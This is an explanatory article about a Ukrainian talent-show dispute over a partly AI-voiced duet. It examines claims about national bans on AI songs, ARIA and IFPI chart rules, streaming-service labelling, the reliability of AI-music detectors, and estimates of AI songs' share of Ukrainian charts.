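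The clearest cases of physically impossible music involve instruments. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) examined output from ten generators and found piano passages with more than ten notes at once, guitar notes beyond the fretboard and wind parts that left no time to breathe. It explains that the models learn which notes tend to occur together, but have no representation of an instrument's mechanics or a player's body. The same reasoning applies to singers, although the paper did not test sung range or singers' breathing. It describes the impossible passages as occasional but does not give their frequency.

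Karol's objection seems most plausible when applied to breathing. *DeepSinger* (2020), which describes an early synthetic singer, reports that its output lacked the breaths and breaks of human singing, and attributes this to the software having no vocal organs. A person who copied such a recording exactly would run out of air. Newer systems learn from finished songs in which people breathe, so they probably reproduce many of the pauses. Modern recordings of human singers are also an unreliable guide to what a person can sing, because producers often cut out breaths and join separate takes into a line that nobody sang in one go.

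There is less research on leaps. *MusicAIR* (2025) compared melodies from its composing program with the human songs they were based on. The human melodies moved by step more often, and their average intervals were smaller. But that program follows explicit musical rules and works differently from Suno or YuE. The study also found the program's melodies smooth despite their larger intervals.

So a generator can produce a vocal part that has too wide a range or leaves too little time to breathe for a particular singer, and perhaps for any singer. How often this happens is unknown. These studies measured recordings and scores but did not test how well people could perform the generated melodies.

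### Was "Red Poppy" the problem?

Karol's claim is wrong if taken literally, because people have sung both parts of this song. Leliuk sang the man's part and Skylerr sang the woman's. The claim is also less plausible if Plisakin wrote the melody, as the credits indicate, since a songwriter in a working pop group would normally write something people can perform.

The evidence from Skylerr is weaker for live singing than for the studio. A singer in a studio can repeat a difficult line until she gets it right, and an engineer can correct the pitch. Reports of her singing it live describe only a fragment at one concert. She is also a professional with a partner to take the other part, and the group may have changed the key when it made the new arrangement. Her version proves that a person can sing the female part in some form, but not that the song suited Petrova.

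Karol may have meant only that the song was a bad choice for this singer because its phrasing came from a machine. That could be true if Petrova learned it from the original and copied Zlata Ko's timing. But Petrova teaches singing, so she would probably have noticed in rehearsal if a phrase left no room for a breath. A difficult melody would not be evidence that software wrote it, because people write difficult melodies too. The tune of the US national anthem spans 19 semitones and is notoriously hard to sing.

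Several ordinary things could explain a weak performance of a song that a person can sing. The simplest is that Petrova sang a duet alone. She had to either leave out the male part, which would have removed the song's contrast, or sing it herself, which can mean a wider range and fewer chances to breathe, because each singer in a duet breathes while the other sings.

The key may have been wrong for her, but no press account of the episode gives the key she sang in or identifies who chose it. If the producers picked the song, as her daughter says, they may not have had her voice in mind, although a suitable key could still have helped. The arrangement also matters, because production can make a dance track with a synthetic voice sound exciting, and a singer who performs the same melody without that production has to supply the energy herself.

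Nerves are another possible explanation, since she was a first-time contestant and had probably waited for hours. Pivovarov said her emotion at times ran ahead of her vocal ability, which fits nerves at least as well as a badly written melody. He disliked the song's origin more than anyone else on the panel, but he did not call the song unsingable.

Karol is an experienced singer and heard the performance in the studio, so her opinion that something in the song did not suit Petrova's voice deserves some weight. But she did not name a specific note, leap or phrase. Nobody in the dispute has cited an analysis of the melody, and the press accounts do not give its range. A musician could settle much of the question in an afternoon by writing down both vocal parts, marking the places to breathe and comparing the result with the key Petrova sang in. Until someone does, it is likelier that Petrova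 struggled because she was nervous and singing a duet alone than because no human could sing the melody.

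## Has any country banned AI songs?

No country is known to have banned AI songs from streaming services. According to ТСН, Pivovarov said on the show that Austria had. Fokus reports a broader version of his claim, that many countries prohibit songs made with AI.

Austria had apparently not banned AI songs by late August, a few weeks before the auditions. The Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung asked its readers then whether the country should bar AI songs from its charts, which would have been an odd question if streaming services there could no longer carry them. In *Soll auch Österreich KI-Songs aus den Charts verbannen?*, Martin Gasser argued that AI copies music rather than writing it and called for laws to stop this, which suggests that Austria had no such law.

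Austria's chart may have changed its rules since. In July the international record industry body IFPI said it was working on rules for AI recordings with charts including the Ö3 Austria Top 40, but there is no sign of an Austrian announcement. The public broadcaster ORF (2025) has guidelines on its own use of AI music, for instance in social media posts. Neither chart rules nor ORF's guidelines would stop anyone from uploading a song.

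The closest match to Pivovarov's claim is Australia, whose record industry had barred recordings made mainly with AI from its charts at the end of August. The most likely explanation is that he confused Austria with Australia, because the news was recent and the countries' Ukrainian names, *Avstriia* and *Avstraliia*, differ by two letters. This isn't proven, since Pivovarov has not said where the claim came from and could have misread something about Austria's own chart.

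Australia has not banned AI songs either. The Australian rule comes from a trade association and applies only to its charts and awards. Australians can still upload AI songs, stream them and earn money from them.

### What Australia's record industry did

In the months before the rule, Brisbane DJ Josh Fawaz had a hit in Australia with a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" that has AI-generated vocals and drums. According to Mix (2026), it spent 16 weeks in the top 20 singles chart, peaked at number two in May and has had more than 48 million streams on Spotify. Information Age reports that it placed fourth on two charts in July, so they may be referring to different charts. Fawaz confirmed using AI after the song's success, then added this to the track's description on Spotify.

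When the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA), which runs the country's official charts, announced the rule on 25 August 2026, it said it was applying principles that IFPI had published in July. It did not mention Fawaz. Mix presents the cover as the reason for the rule, and the cover may have made the matter more urgent. The cover closely parallels "Red Poppy", since people wrote "Like a Prayer" decades before song generators existed and only the recording involved AI.

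Information Age reported that the rule began on 28 August, while Mix reported 30 August. According to ARIA's FAQ, the rule first applied to the chart dated Monday 31 August, which came out on Friday 28 August.

A recording made with generative AI must now be "substantially human made" to enter the charts. ARIA says this means human creative input must be the main driver of the work. A track is ineligible if AI generates the lead vocal or the performance on a key instrument. Music generated entirely from a prompt is also ineligible, even if a person mixes and edits it afterwards. But a track can have AI backing vocals under a human lead, or AI playing a few of the less important instruments. ARIA ignores minor uses such as AI mastering, AI drum machines and reverb.

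The songwriting requirement is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported an ARIA statement that people must have written the song as well as performed the lead vocal and primary instruments. However, the AI clause in ARIA's code of practice refers only to the "creative elements" of a recording. Neither the clause nor the definitions ARIA uses to apply it mention songwriting.

A recording must also comply with the law, including copyright law, and must not raise concerns about manipulated streams or sales. The code lets ARIA exclude recordings that break any AI labelling standard the industry or the law requires.

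Anyone who submits a release must declare how it used generative AI. ARIA relies on that declaration to enforce these rules and does not scan recordings. If someone raises a credible concern, ARIA asks the rights holder for more information and lets them present evidence before it decides.

A rights holder who disagrees with the decision can take it to ARIA's Chart & Marketing Committee, which consists of senior executives from member companies. Committee members normally have up to 48 hours to respond, and those who don't are counted as agreeing with the recommendation under review. The committee then makes its own recommendation to the ARIA board, whose majority vote is final. Board members whose company has a connection to the recording can't take part.

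ARIA can refuse or remove a recording it finds ineligible, correct its past chart positions, withdraw its gold and platinum certifications and ask for its number one awards back. The recording also can't win an ARIA Award. Since the new criteria apply to charts dated from 31 August, Fawaz's earlier placings seem unaffected.

ARIA says that any process for removing recordings must be transparent, and its rules are public. But it won't publish a list of the recordings it has excluded, doesn't comment on individual cases and keeps disputes confidential, so outsiders can't check whether it applies the rules consistently.

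### Charts in other countries

Sweden acted before Australia. In January 2026 the Swedish branch of IFPI excluded "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine"), by the AI artist Jacub, from the official chart because it was mainly AI-generated. The song remained on Spotify's own charts. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), an opinion article by Steve Canfield, quotes the team's unsuccessful defence that human songwriters and producers had made the song through a "human-driven creative process".

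On 30 July IFPI published principles for official charts worldwide. A chart should leave out a recording made with generative AI if there is reason to believe that it fails any of six criteria:

- The AI service is properly authorised and lawful.
- The recording is substantially human made.
- It raises no concerns about manipulation.
- It complies with the law, including copyright and people's rights in their own voice and likeness.
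- Its release does not breach the AI service's terms.
- Streaming services and other outlets tell listeners about the use of AI, as far as laws or industry standards require.

IFPI has applied these principles to the charts it manages itself, which cover 28 countries in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It listed 24 more countries, including Australia, Austria, Germany, Poland and Sweden, where it was working with national bodies. Charts in those 24 countries had not necessarily changed their rules yet.

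Eleven music companies with a stake in the outcome, including Sony, Universal and Warner, had proposed the principles the day before IFPI's announcement. They compete with AI music for listeners and license their recordings to AI services, so the first criterion gives them considerable influence over which services count as authorised. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*, the song generator Suno has settled with Warner, while Universal and Sony are still suing it. It is hard to say whether such a service is "properly authorised".

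ARIA left this criterion out of its chart rules for now because licensing is still developing. Its awards rules do include it, as Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia's official charts* reports.

ARIA separates acceptable from unacceptable uses of AI using two voluntary labels that IFPI and seven other organisations announced on 10 July. "AI-generated" means generative AI made all or the primary portion of a recording's creative elements. ARIA's version of the definition gives a lead vocal and a key instrumental performance as examples. "AI-assisted" means people substantially created the recording and performed the lead vocal and primary instruments, but used generative AI for some expressive elements. Smithsonian Magazine describes the proposed icons as an upper-case "AI" and a lower-case "ai". The labels don't cover lyrics, composition, videos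 or cover art, according to IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026).

Ukraine is on neither of IFPI's lists. The charts "Red Poppy" topped there belong to YouTube and Apple Music, but IFPI's principles are for official national charts. The coaches cited no Ukrainian rule on charts or labelling, and no such rule is known to have applied to the song.

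Radio has few rules of this kind even in Australia. ACMA's *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* (2026) announced that commercial stations must tell listeners when a synthetic voice hosts a regular programme or reads the news. The requirement applies to presenters, so a station can play a synthetic singer without telling listeners. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, has asked radio stations to adopt rules like those for the charts.

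### What streaming services do

Streaming services mostly label AI songs rather than remove them. Some look for AI themselves, while others wait for someone to declare it. Deezer, a French service, has its own detector and has tagged AI-generated tracks since June 2025. It also withholds royalties for streams it considers fraudulent. Deezer says these made up as much as 85 percent of the plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025. TIDAL, a smaller service, announced in June 2026 that it would tag fully AI-generated tracks and stop paying royalties on them. Qobuz, another streaming service, also tags such tracks and removes those that impersonate artists or are used to manipulate plays.

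Apple Music and Spotify rely on labels, distributors and artists to disclose the use of AI. Since March 2026, Apple has let record labels and distributors tag the use of AI in a track, its composition, its artwork or its video. According to Far Out's *Apple Music introduces AI "transparency" tags for AI music*, the threshold for tagging is a "material portion" of the work. In April, Spotify began testing tags in its song credits for artists who choose to disclose their use of AI. It also introduced a verification badge for artists, but profiles that mainly represent an AI persona were not eligible at launch.

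Streaming services do remove some songs. The Music, an Australian magazine, reports that they took down "I Run" by HAVEN., which also lost its place in the UK chart. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had deleted more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in a year, but that figure is for spam and does not show how many of the tracks involved AI.

The closest thing to the ban Pivovarov described is a company policy. Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore, which distribute musicians' recordings to streaming services, said in April that they automatically block tracks made even partly with unlicensed AI services. This can keep a song off streaming services, but it is not a country's law, and a musician could look for another distributor.

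### How reliable is detection?

Detectors look for traces that AI generators leave in the sound. Billboard, the US chart publisher, uses Deezer's detector to identify AI songs on its charts, but neither Billboard's use of it nor Deezer's upload figures show how often it is wrong. Catherine Strong, a sociologist at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that detection keeps getting harder as AI improves, and that it may be difficult to prove that a song has exceeded some threshold of AI input.

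Mistakes can affect human musicians too. MusicHub, a distributor that rejects some releases as AI-made, lets artists appeal if they think it wrongly rejected their music. They have seven days to ask for a review and generally need a video showing that someone sang or played the parts. A musician who didn't film the session may have trouble proving this afterwards.

A detector that works well on new uploads can do worse on a chart if a smaller share of the charting songs is AI-made. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it catches 95 percent of AI tracks and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. If half of 1,000 uploads are AI-made, it correctly flags 475 tracks and wrongly flags five, so about 1 percent of its flags are mistakes. If only 20 of 1,000 charting songs are AI-made, it correctly flags 19 and wrongly flags about ten, so about a third of its flags are mistakes.

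AI tracks made up more than half of new uploads to Deezer on peak days in June, but fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1 to 3 percent of its streams. A chart compiler would therefore need to check each flagged song by other means before removing it.

A song like "Red Poppy" is probably harder to classify than a fully generated one, because it combines a human voice with a synthetic one. Even a detector that identified Zlata Ko's voice could not determine who wrote her melody.

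### Putting "Red Poppy" through the rules

The original version, with Leliuk's human voice and Zlata Ko's synthetic one, most likely counts as "AI-generated". The label definitions and ARIA's examples don't mention duets, but ARIA says that "a lead vocal generated by AI" makes a track ineligible. On the plainest reading, that includes a track with one synthetic lead and one human lead. The group could argue that the recording is "substantially human made" overall because it has a human singer, a human songwriter and perhaps human musicians. ARIA says it judges each recording on its own facts.

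A better argument would depend on how the group made the voice, which is unknown. ARIA treats a recording as AI-assisted when AI materially changed a human performance, and gives the example of a translation made with a voice-to-voice tool. The original might be AI-assisted and eligible if the group used voice conversion, but it would not be if software generated the singing from a score or a prompt, even though the results could sound much the same.

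The original would also count as AI-generated if software generated the main instruments, even if a person had sung both parts.

If people performed every part of Skylerr's version, as she says, it needs neither label. That holds even if Plisakin used AI to help write the song, because the labels don't cover composition.

| IFPI criterion | Original version | Skylerr version |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised and lawful AI service | Cannot be decided; nobody has named the software | No AI service, by her account |
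| Substantially human made | Probably fails because of the female lead | Passes, by her account |
| No manipulation concerns | No known concern | No known concern |
| Complies with the law | Cannot be decided without knowing how the group made the voice | No known problem |
| Within the AI service's terms | Cannot be decided | Does not apply |
| AI use signalled to listeners | Unclear | Nothing to signal |

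IFPI's principles exclude a recording only if there is reason to believe it fails a criterion. The open questions about the software would not be enough to exclude the original, but its female lead vocal probably would. On the last criterion, no outlet has reported whether the track carries Apple's AI tag.

In Australia, the original would therefore probably be ineligible, while the Skylerr version could enter the chart. ARIA treats a re-recording with human performers as a new recording, so the Skylerr version would not inherit the original's chart history or position.

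None of these rules would have affected Petrova, because they apply to recordings and she sang the song live. If 1+1 had released her performance as a single with human musicians, it would have been eligible even for the Australian chart that Pivovarov probably had in mind.

### Do the rules examine the right thing?

Canfield objects in Hypebot that the new rules deal with who performed a recording and barely consider who wrote the song. A singer could perform a song written entirely by a program, with a band, and need neither label. Plisakin, who is credited with writing "Red Poppy" himself, would lose his place in the chart because software generated the vocals for half of it.

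Pivovarov wanted nearly the opposite, since he had complained to Petrova about the writing. Under the label definitions, a chart could be full of songs that programs wrote, as long as people sang and played them.

Canfield acknowledges a good reason for the gap. A generated performance leaves traces in the sound, but no test can distinguish a program's verse from a person's, so a detector can't enforce a rule on writing. That is a weaker reason for not asking about writing at all, because ARIA already relies on musicians' declarations about their vocals and could ask about the words and melody the same way. Canfield also points out that Apple's tags had a category for composition four months before the industry announced labels without one.

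The other objection is that a chart should count what people play. Kleine Zeitung had ChatGPT write this side of its debate and labelled the comment accordingly. According to the comment, if people stream an AI song millions of times, a chart without it does not reflect reality. ARIA's own code supports this argument, because it states that the purpose of the charts is to report accurately on the music Australia consumes.

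In its answers to questions about the rule, ARIA describes the charts as a record of human music and says that streams and sales still decide the positions, and that a chart position has never been an endorsement. But it also says that it has no interest in "celebrating the success" of AI music without human artistry, and Herd objected to a chart that "rewards" unlicensed AI output. If a chart position is not an endorsement, the reason for excluding AI songs is less clear.

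Removing a popular AI song makes ARIA's chart a worse measure of how many people want a record. ARIA could reply that it already leaves out free copies and tries to count only one when a fan buys four copies of the same record at once, but those exclusions make the measure more accurate. In the week of 24 August, Fawaz's cover was 14 places above a new song by Madonna and Kylie Minogue on one of the dance charts, according to Information Age. If ARIA took the cover out the following week, as the rule implies, every song below it moved up without gaining any listeners.

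The case for excluding AI songs from a chart is stronger if the chart is partly a prize. Radio programmers and record companies notice a high position, which can bring a musician more work, so a human singer who misses the top ten because of a synthetic one may lose that work. But Strong told Information Age that if radio stations and other outlets keep playing AI songs, the income lost through exclusion might be too small to deter anyone from making them.

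A chart could also keep an AI song in its place and label it as AI. Listeners would then see both what is popular and whether it was made with AI. Labeling would not satisfy people who regard a chart position as a reward, and it would depend on honest declarations as much as exclusion does.

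## How many AI songs do Ukrainians listen to, and who makes them?

Pivovarov's claim about Ukrainian listeners is better supported than the one about Austria. In 2026 a Ukrainian project, Bezodnya Music, compared music charts in five countries and found that AI songs' share of plays was highest in Ukraine, at about 24 percent. That doesn't show that Ukraine ranks first in the world, and the figure is lower than the 33 percent Pivovarov gave.

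Press accounts differ on how strong the claim was. In 1+1's preview, the claim is that Ukraine leads the world. Obozrevatel reported that Pivovarov cited a study in which Ukraine is ahead of other countries, which is close to what Bezodnya found. According to ТСН, he said only that AI music was becoming wildly popular in Ukraine while other countries banned it, and the part about Ukraine is true.

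The nearest published figure to 33 percent is an estimate by Oleksii Yefymenko, founder of the Ukrainian music analytics platform NUAM, that AI generated 34 percent of all music released in Ukraine in 2025. *Write me a hit song* (2025), an investigation by the Ukrainian news site NGL.media, rounds this to "one-third" at the top of the article. Pivovarov may have remembered that fraction and attached it to Bezodnya's ranking, though this is a guess. The estimate and the ranking measure different things, because a track that nobody plays counts as a release just as a hit does.

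### The five-country study

Bezodnya Music analysed 15 charts from YouTube Music, Spotify and Apple Music in Ukraine, Poland, France, Britain and the United States. In Ukraine, AI songs accounted for 36 percent of plays on YouTube Music, 9 percent on Apple Music and 4 percent on Spotify. The project published its results on Instagram, and Obozrevatel reported them on 14 July 2026, so the data can't cover most of the summer in which "Red Poppy" was a hit.

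Press reports of the study don't give the dates of the charts, the figures for the other four countries or the way Bezodnya identified AI songs. Without the other countries' figures, the size of Ukraine's lead is unclear. A Ukrainian team would also probably recognise an anonymous Ukrainian channel more easily than a French or Polish one. If the team relied on its own knowledge of the scene, it would have missed more AI songs abroad than at home, making Ukraine's lead look bigger than it is.

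Even what the 36 percent measures is a little uncertain. Obozrevatel described it as a share of musical works in July and as a share of plays in November. The November description fits better with the overall 24 percent, which both articles describe as a share of plays.

The 24 percent total depends heavily on YouTube. A plain average of the figures for YouTube (36 percent), Apple Music (9 percent) and Spotify (4 percent) is about 16 percent, so Bezodnya must have given YouTube more weight, presumably because its chart had more plays. If all the other plays came from Apple Music, YouTube's share of plays *y* would satisfy 36*y* + 9(1 − *y*) = 24, which gives about 56 percent. If they all came from Spotify, replacing the 9 with a 4 gives about 63 percent. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the true share is between about 52 and 66 percent.

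That is a believable share for Ukraine. NGL.media says that YouTube Music was twice as popular as Spotify in the last available data, from before the full-scale invasion, and that Apple Music was much smaller. If YouTube has exactly twice Spotify's plays, a split of 61 percent for YouTube, 31 for Spotify and 8 for Apple Music produces the 24 percent total. So Bezodnya's numbers are at least consistent with one another and with what else is known about the market.

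But this also means that part of Ukraine's lead could come from which apps people use. If AI songs did as well on each service in another country as they do in Ukraine, but Spotify had 60 percent of the plays there and the other two had 20 percent each, that country's total would be 11.4 percent, less than half of Ukraine's. Comparing the countries one service at a time would avoid this problem, but the press has not published those figures.

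### First of five

Five countries are too few to support a claim about the world, and there were AI hits in countries Bezodnya didn't examine. Pulse Z, a European news site, reports that the Swedish song by the AI artist Jacub had more than five million Spotify streams and was the country's biggest song of 2026 at that point, though the official chart excluded it. It also describes a Dutch protest song against asylum centres by someone who makes music with AI and calls himself JW "Broken Veteran". These hits show that Ukraine wasn't an obvious outlier, although one hit doesn't establish a country's overall share of AI songs.

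Russia is the best-documented case outside the five. *Стабильно в топе* (2026), an article by the Russian news service НСН, quotes Konstantin Vlasenko of the label Koala Music, who said AI music was steady at about 10 percent of Russian charts, down from a peak of about 15. Igor Kraev, founder of the music portal TopHit, put it at 4 percent of Yandex Music's weekly chart. Those estimates date from February. By July, according to *Zivert, Icegergert и сгенерированные ИИ "артисты"* (2026) in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, several AI songs had made TopHit's top ten for the first half of the year, a first for a Russian chart. Russia's share was probably lower than Ukraine's, but the Russian estimates seem to count songs rather than plays, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

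Charts also cover only the week's most popular songs, leaving out old favourites and most album tracks. Nobody has measured AI's share of everything Ukrainians play. If, for illustration, chart songs made up a fifth of listening, and AI's share were 24 percent in the charts and 3 percent elsewhere (the top of Deezer's range for all streams), AI songs would account for about 7 percent of the total.

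### Other counts

NGL.media's investigation is the only Ukrainian count with a fully described method. Its journalists collected all 586 songs that appeared in YouTube's weekly Ukrainian top 100 between January and September 2025. They ran each song through two detectors, one from the French sound research institute IRCAM and one from SubmitHub, a music promotion site. SubmitHub's detector had done better in an earlier test on obviously generated songs and popular songs that people had certainly written, so the journalists based their results on it. They marked a song as AI if its probability score was 60 percent or more. About one or two songs in a hundred met that threshold at the start of the year, compared with 14 in September.

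That threshold is fairly low, and NGL.media warned that a marked song might only sound as if AI had made it. A test on easy examples is also weak evidence of how well the detector handles songs that mix human and generated parts. Still, the journalists used the same detector throughout, so its errors would have had to change a great deal during the year to produce a rise that large.

The business news site Ekonomichna Pravda tried a different approach in early 2026. Its article, which slovo.odessa.ua reprinted, concluded that at least one in five songs in a week's top 100 might be AI-generated. It didn't trust detectors and looked for indirect signs instead:

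- no information about the author, and no social media pages or contact details
- a recently created channel
- many tracks uploaded within a short period
- an AI-generated video

These signs reflect how someone does business more than how they make music. A shy teenager who records at home, has just opened a channel and uses a generated video would show several of them. "Red Poppy" might show none of them, because it has a named songwriter and a well-known group behind it.

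Obozrevatel's articles on the 2026 charts suggest that AI songs were especially common near the top. Obozrevatel reported on 16 June that five of YouTube's ten most popular videos the day before were AI songs. It counted six in mid-July, and its *7 из 10 песен* lists five at the beginning of autumn. If AI songs cluster in the highest places, their share of plays will be greater than their share of songs. Ekonomichna Pravda's figure of 20 percent of songs and Bezodnya's figure of 36 percent of plays may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

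The figures for Apple Music are very different. The Telegram channel "що ти знаєш про Бобула?" ("what do you know about Bobul?") estimated that AI tracks made up under 10 percent of Apple's top 100 for Ukraine in 2026, according to Wave RBC.UA, which notes that the channel gave no method. The estimate is consistent with Bezodnya's 9 percent for the same service, although the channel's figure is a share of songs over a year and Bezodnya's is a share of plays over a shorter period.

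| Count | Period | What it measured | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGL.media | January 2025 | Songs in YouTube's weekly top 100 | 1–2% |
| NGL.media | September 2025 | The same | 14% |
| Ekonomichna Pravda | Early 2026 | Songs in YouTube's weekly top 100 | At least 20%, from indirect signs |
| Bezodnya Music | By mid-July 2026 | Plays in YouTube Music, Apple Music and Spotify charts | 24% |
| "що ти знаєш про Бобула?" | 2026 | Songs in Apple Music's yearly top 100 | Under 10% |

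The figures in the table come from different methods, so they can't be read as a single upward trend. But nobody who has looked at YouTube disputes that the numbers are rising, and NGL.media's figures show a steep rise before "Red Poppy" existed.

### Where "Red Poppy" belongs

Obozrevatel counted "Red Poppy" among July's six AI songs because its voice is synthetic. Counting only songs made entirely by software would exclude it and leave at most five, perhaps fewer, because it is not known who wrote the others.

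Reclassifying one song changes a count of 100 songs by one percentage point, but a big hit can change a count of plays by more. "Red Poppy" had over 1.6 million YouTube views in one week of June. If it had 4 percent of the plays in Bezodnya's YouTube chart, counting it as human would lower YouTube's AI share from 36 to 32 percent. If YouTube also supplied 60 percent of all plays, the national AI share would fall from 24 to about 21.6 percent. Counting the song as half AI, which is arguably fairer for a duet with one synthetic singer, would put the national share at about 22.8 percent.

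One song alone is therefore unlikely to have put Ukraine in first place, unless another country was very close behind. The larger uncertainty is how many other chart songs mix human and AI work. Some of the anonymous tracks may have human lyrics, which would lower the strict total. Known musicians may also be using generated instruments or backing vocals without saying so, which would raise the broad total.

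The Skylerr version could also cause errors, because anyone who sorts a chart by title might count it as AI along with the original.

### Why is Ukraine's share so high?

YouTube's popularity is the best-supported explanation. AI songs do four times as well there as on Apple Music and nine times as well as on Spotify, and YouTube accounts for more than half of the plays Bezodnya counted. But this doesn't explain why AI songs do so well on YouTube. Yefymenko told NGL.media that YouTube has no commercial reason to hold back music that has become popular, because listeners would go to Apple Music or Spotify instead. That may be true, but it would apply equally to YouTube in Poland.

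The war may have helped AI songs spread by quickly raising demand for new Ukrainian-language music, which software can produce in minutes. Ukrainian-language songs rose from 33 percent of music consumption before the full-scale invasion to 57 percent in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian-language music consumption jumps to 57%*, which cites the culture ministry and research by the label pomitni. This explanation is plausible, and Amaya Roma and Y.K. Music, two of the most successful AI acts of 2025, had hits in Ukrainian. But nobody has tested it, for example by checking whether AI's share is higher among Ukrainian-language songs than among others. Two of the five AI songs in the June top ten had Russian titles, so a shortage of Ukrainian songs can't be the whole explanation.

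Release figures give no reason to think Ukraine's supply of AI music is exceptional. NUAM identified 35,466 AI tracks of Ukrainian origin in 2025, about 97 a day, and 3,657 in February 2026, about 131 a day, according to dev.ua's *Spotify removed over 13% of Ukrainian AI-generated tracks last year*. Worldwide, almost 40 percent of the music released in July 2026 used AI, as Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) reports. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different periods and music that "used AI" is a broader category than music that AI generated.

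Weak enforcement has the same limitation. NUAM found that 4,739 of those 35,466 tracks (13.4 percent) could no longer be played on Spotify. (dev.ua mistakenly calls this a share of all Ukrainian tracks.) Of the 20 profiles with the most tracks, only three had lost any. One of them lost all 426 of its tracks, while an account with 1,116 tracks, an average of three a day over a year, lost none. Spotify's removals are patchy, but Spotify operates in all five of the countries Bezodnya studied, and AI songs do worse there than on any other service in Ukraine.

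Yefymenko also blames taste, saying that Ukrainian listeners like low-quality music. That is an opinion, and there is no data to support its unflattering comparison with other countries. *Ukrainians' Music Preferences 2026* (2026), a survey by the polling company Gradus, gives a more sympathetic picture of how people listen. In it, 43 percent of respondents said they play music from time to time when in the mood, 29 percent play it during activities like commuting or cleaning, and almost one in five have it on constantly at home. People who play music while doing something else may not wonder who is singing, but surely people in other countries listen this way too.

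Market size could also be a factor. A song needs far fewer plays to reach the top ten in Ukraine than in the United States, so a few viral tracks can take a large share. This might help explain the gap with the United States, but not a gap with Poland, whose population is roughly similar in size.

So YouTube's importance explains much of the 24 percent, and demand for Ukrainian songs may explain some of the rest. Without figures for the other four countries, it's unclear whether either factor explains Ukraine's lead over them.

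### The people behind the channels

Many of the hits have no known maker. The first big one in NGL.media's account is "The Mist Dances Across the Earth", a Ukrainian club track that Y.K. Music released in May 2025. It passed 23 million plays on YouTube and YouTube Music and was still in the top 20 that November. NGL.media wrote to the address on the channel and got no answer, and the producers and critics it interviewed didn't know who made the track.

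Most of the channels whose AI tracks reached the top 100 presented themselves as collections of popular Ukrainian music rather than as artists, according to Ekonomichna Pravda. They gave their uploads generic titles such as "Dance song about jealousy, broken love and night thoughts". Olha Tyshchuk, who runs the agency Tyshchuk Digital HUB, told the site that operators usually pay $100 to $500 for a channel that already earns advertising money instead of building one. Some teams can upload a hundred generated videos with one click. They expect YouTube to cut off a channel's income after three or four months, so they collect as many views as they can and then send the audience to the next channel.

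Amaya Roma, whose songs "Night" and "Zero" spread on TikTok, seems to have worked this way. Its channel stopped earning money in December 2025 and posted no new videos afterward, but its compilations and albums directed listeners to another channel, DJ Kaifar. In the week Ekonomichna Pravda examined, DJ Kaifar had four tracks with signs of AI in the top 100. If about 20 songs in that chart were AI-made, a fifth of them came from one operation. In July 2026, a channel called AI MOVA had two of the six AI songs in the top ten. The number of AI songs in a chart is therefore a poor guide to how many people make them. Yefymenko's count of fully AI-made Ukrainian acts grew from 101 in 2024 to more than 700 by October 2025.

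Transportna, the supposed post-punk band with Lithuanian connections, put more work into seeming real. But the words at the end of its song "As if in a Movie" describe the sound of rain growing louder, absorbing the music and cutting off. Someone had evidently typed this as an instruction for the ending, and the software treated it as lyrics. This is stronger evidence of AI use than a detector could provide, but it is available only when people release a song without noticing such a mistake.

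Other makers are known by name, including Plisakin and Leliuk. Marshroot's "Perebolyt" ("The pain will pass") had several million plays, according to 24 Kanal. Marshroot is a soldier named Tvortsov, who has been open about the generated vocals. 24 Kanal doesn't say whether he also wrote the words and music, so his share of the work is unclear. But he has little in common with someone who buys a channel for $200 and expects to abandon it by spring. He is also a real soldier, unlike the invented bloggers Karol complained about on the show, who pose as soldiers.

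Pivovarov opposed tolerating AI music in general, so his objection applies to both groups. Both are also counted the same way. A listener who minds being deceived has reason to distinguish between them, because Tvortsov told people what he had done, while Transportna kept claiming to be a band.

### Songs with a Russian connection

In September 2026 Obozrevatel wrote that Karol had warned about AI songs "with a Russian trace" filling Ukrainian charts. The warning took up one sentence at the end of its survey of the autumn charts, which didn't name the songs or give any evidence for her claim. The accusation is serious in a country at war, because Ukrainians could be unknowingly sending money to Russia or taking in Russian messages.

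The most specific suspicion is about Amaya Roma. According to 24 Kanal, the act belongs to Tbilisi Records, a label that also works on Russian-language projects, communicates in Russian and has a page on the Russian social network VK. 24 Kanal calls this a possible link with Russia. These details suggest that the label does business with Russian speakers and wants an audience in Russia, where VK is popular. They don't establish who owns the label, where the money goes or whether anyone in the Russian state is involved. Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia, and people in many former Soviet countries do business in Russian. 24 Kanal doesn't cite a company register or payment records, which could show who owns the label.

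Obozrevatel's list of the June top ten contains two more candidates. It calls "Dym" ("Smoke") by voidchorus a *russkaia* AI song, a word that can refer to the language as well as the country. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, so the language alone doesn't show where a song was made. The other candidate is "A mozhe ty mene poliubysh" ("Maybe you'll fall in love with me") by DNK and TEMRA, which Obozrevatel calls a Russian-language AI project from Belarus, Russia's ally in the war. The song was number one on 15 June and still in the top ten in the autumn. It is closer to what Karol described, because its title is Ukrainian and a listener would have no reason to suspect a foreign origin. But Obozrevatel didn't explain the basis for its description.

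On 5 October 2026 24 Kanal reported that hundreds of AI-made Russian songs praising the occupying forces and justifying the war had appeared on streaming services. It said Russian propagandists were using Suno and Udio on a large scale, and that Spotify and YouTube label such content. The Russian state did not necessarily order all of these songs, because a private enthusiast can make one in minutes. There is no sign of them among the hits in Ukraine. The AI songs in Obozrevatel's top tens have titles about love, summer and drinking.

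There is therefore good evidence that people make pro-war Russian songs with AI, and some reason to suspect that people with Russian or Belarusian connections made a few of the dance tracks popular in Ukraine. No one has published evidence that those dance tracks carry propaganda or that the Russian state is behind them. Karol's worry is reasonable even where it is unproven, because an anonymous channel could be run from Moscow as easily as from Lviv. It would be a good argument for making services identify who uploads a song. It doesn't apply to "Red Poppy", because the song's makers are known and are Ukrainian.

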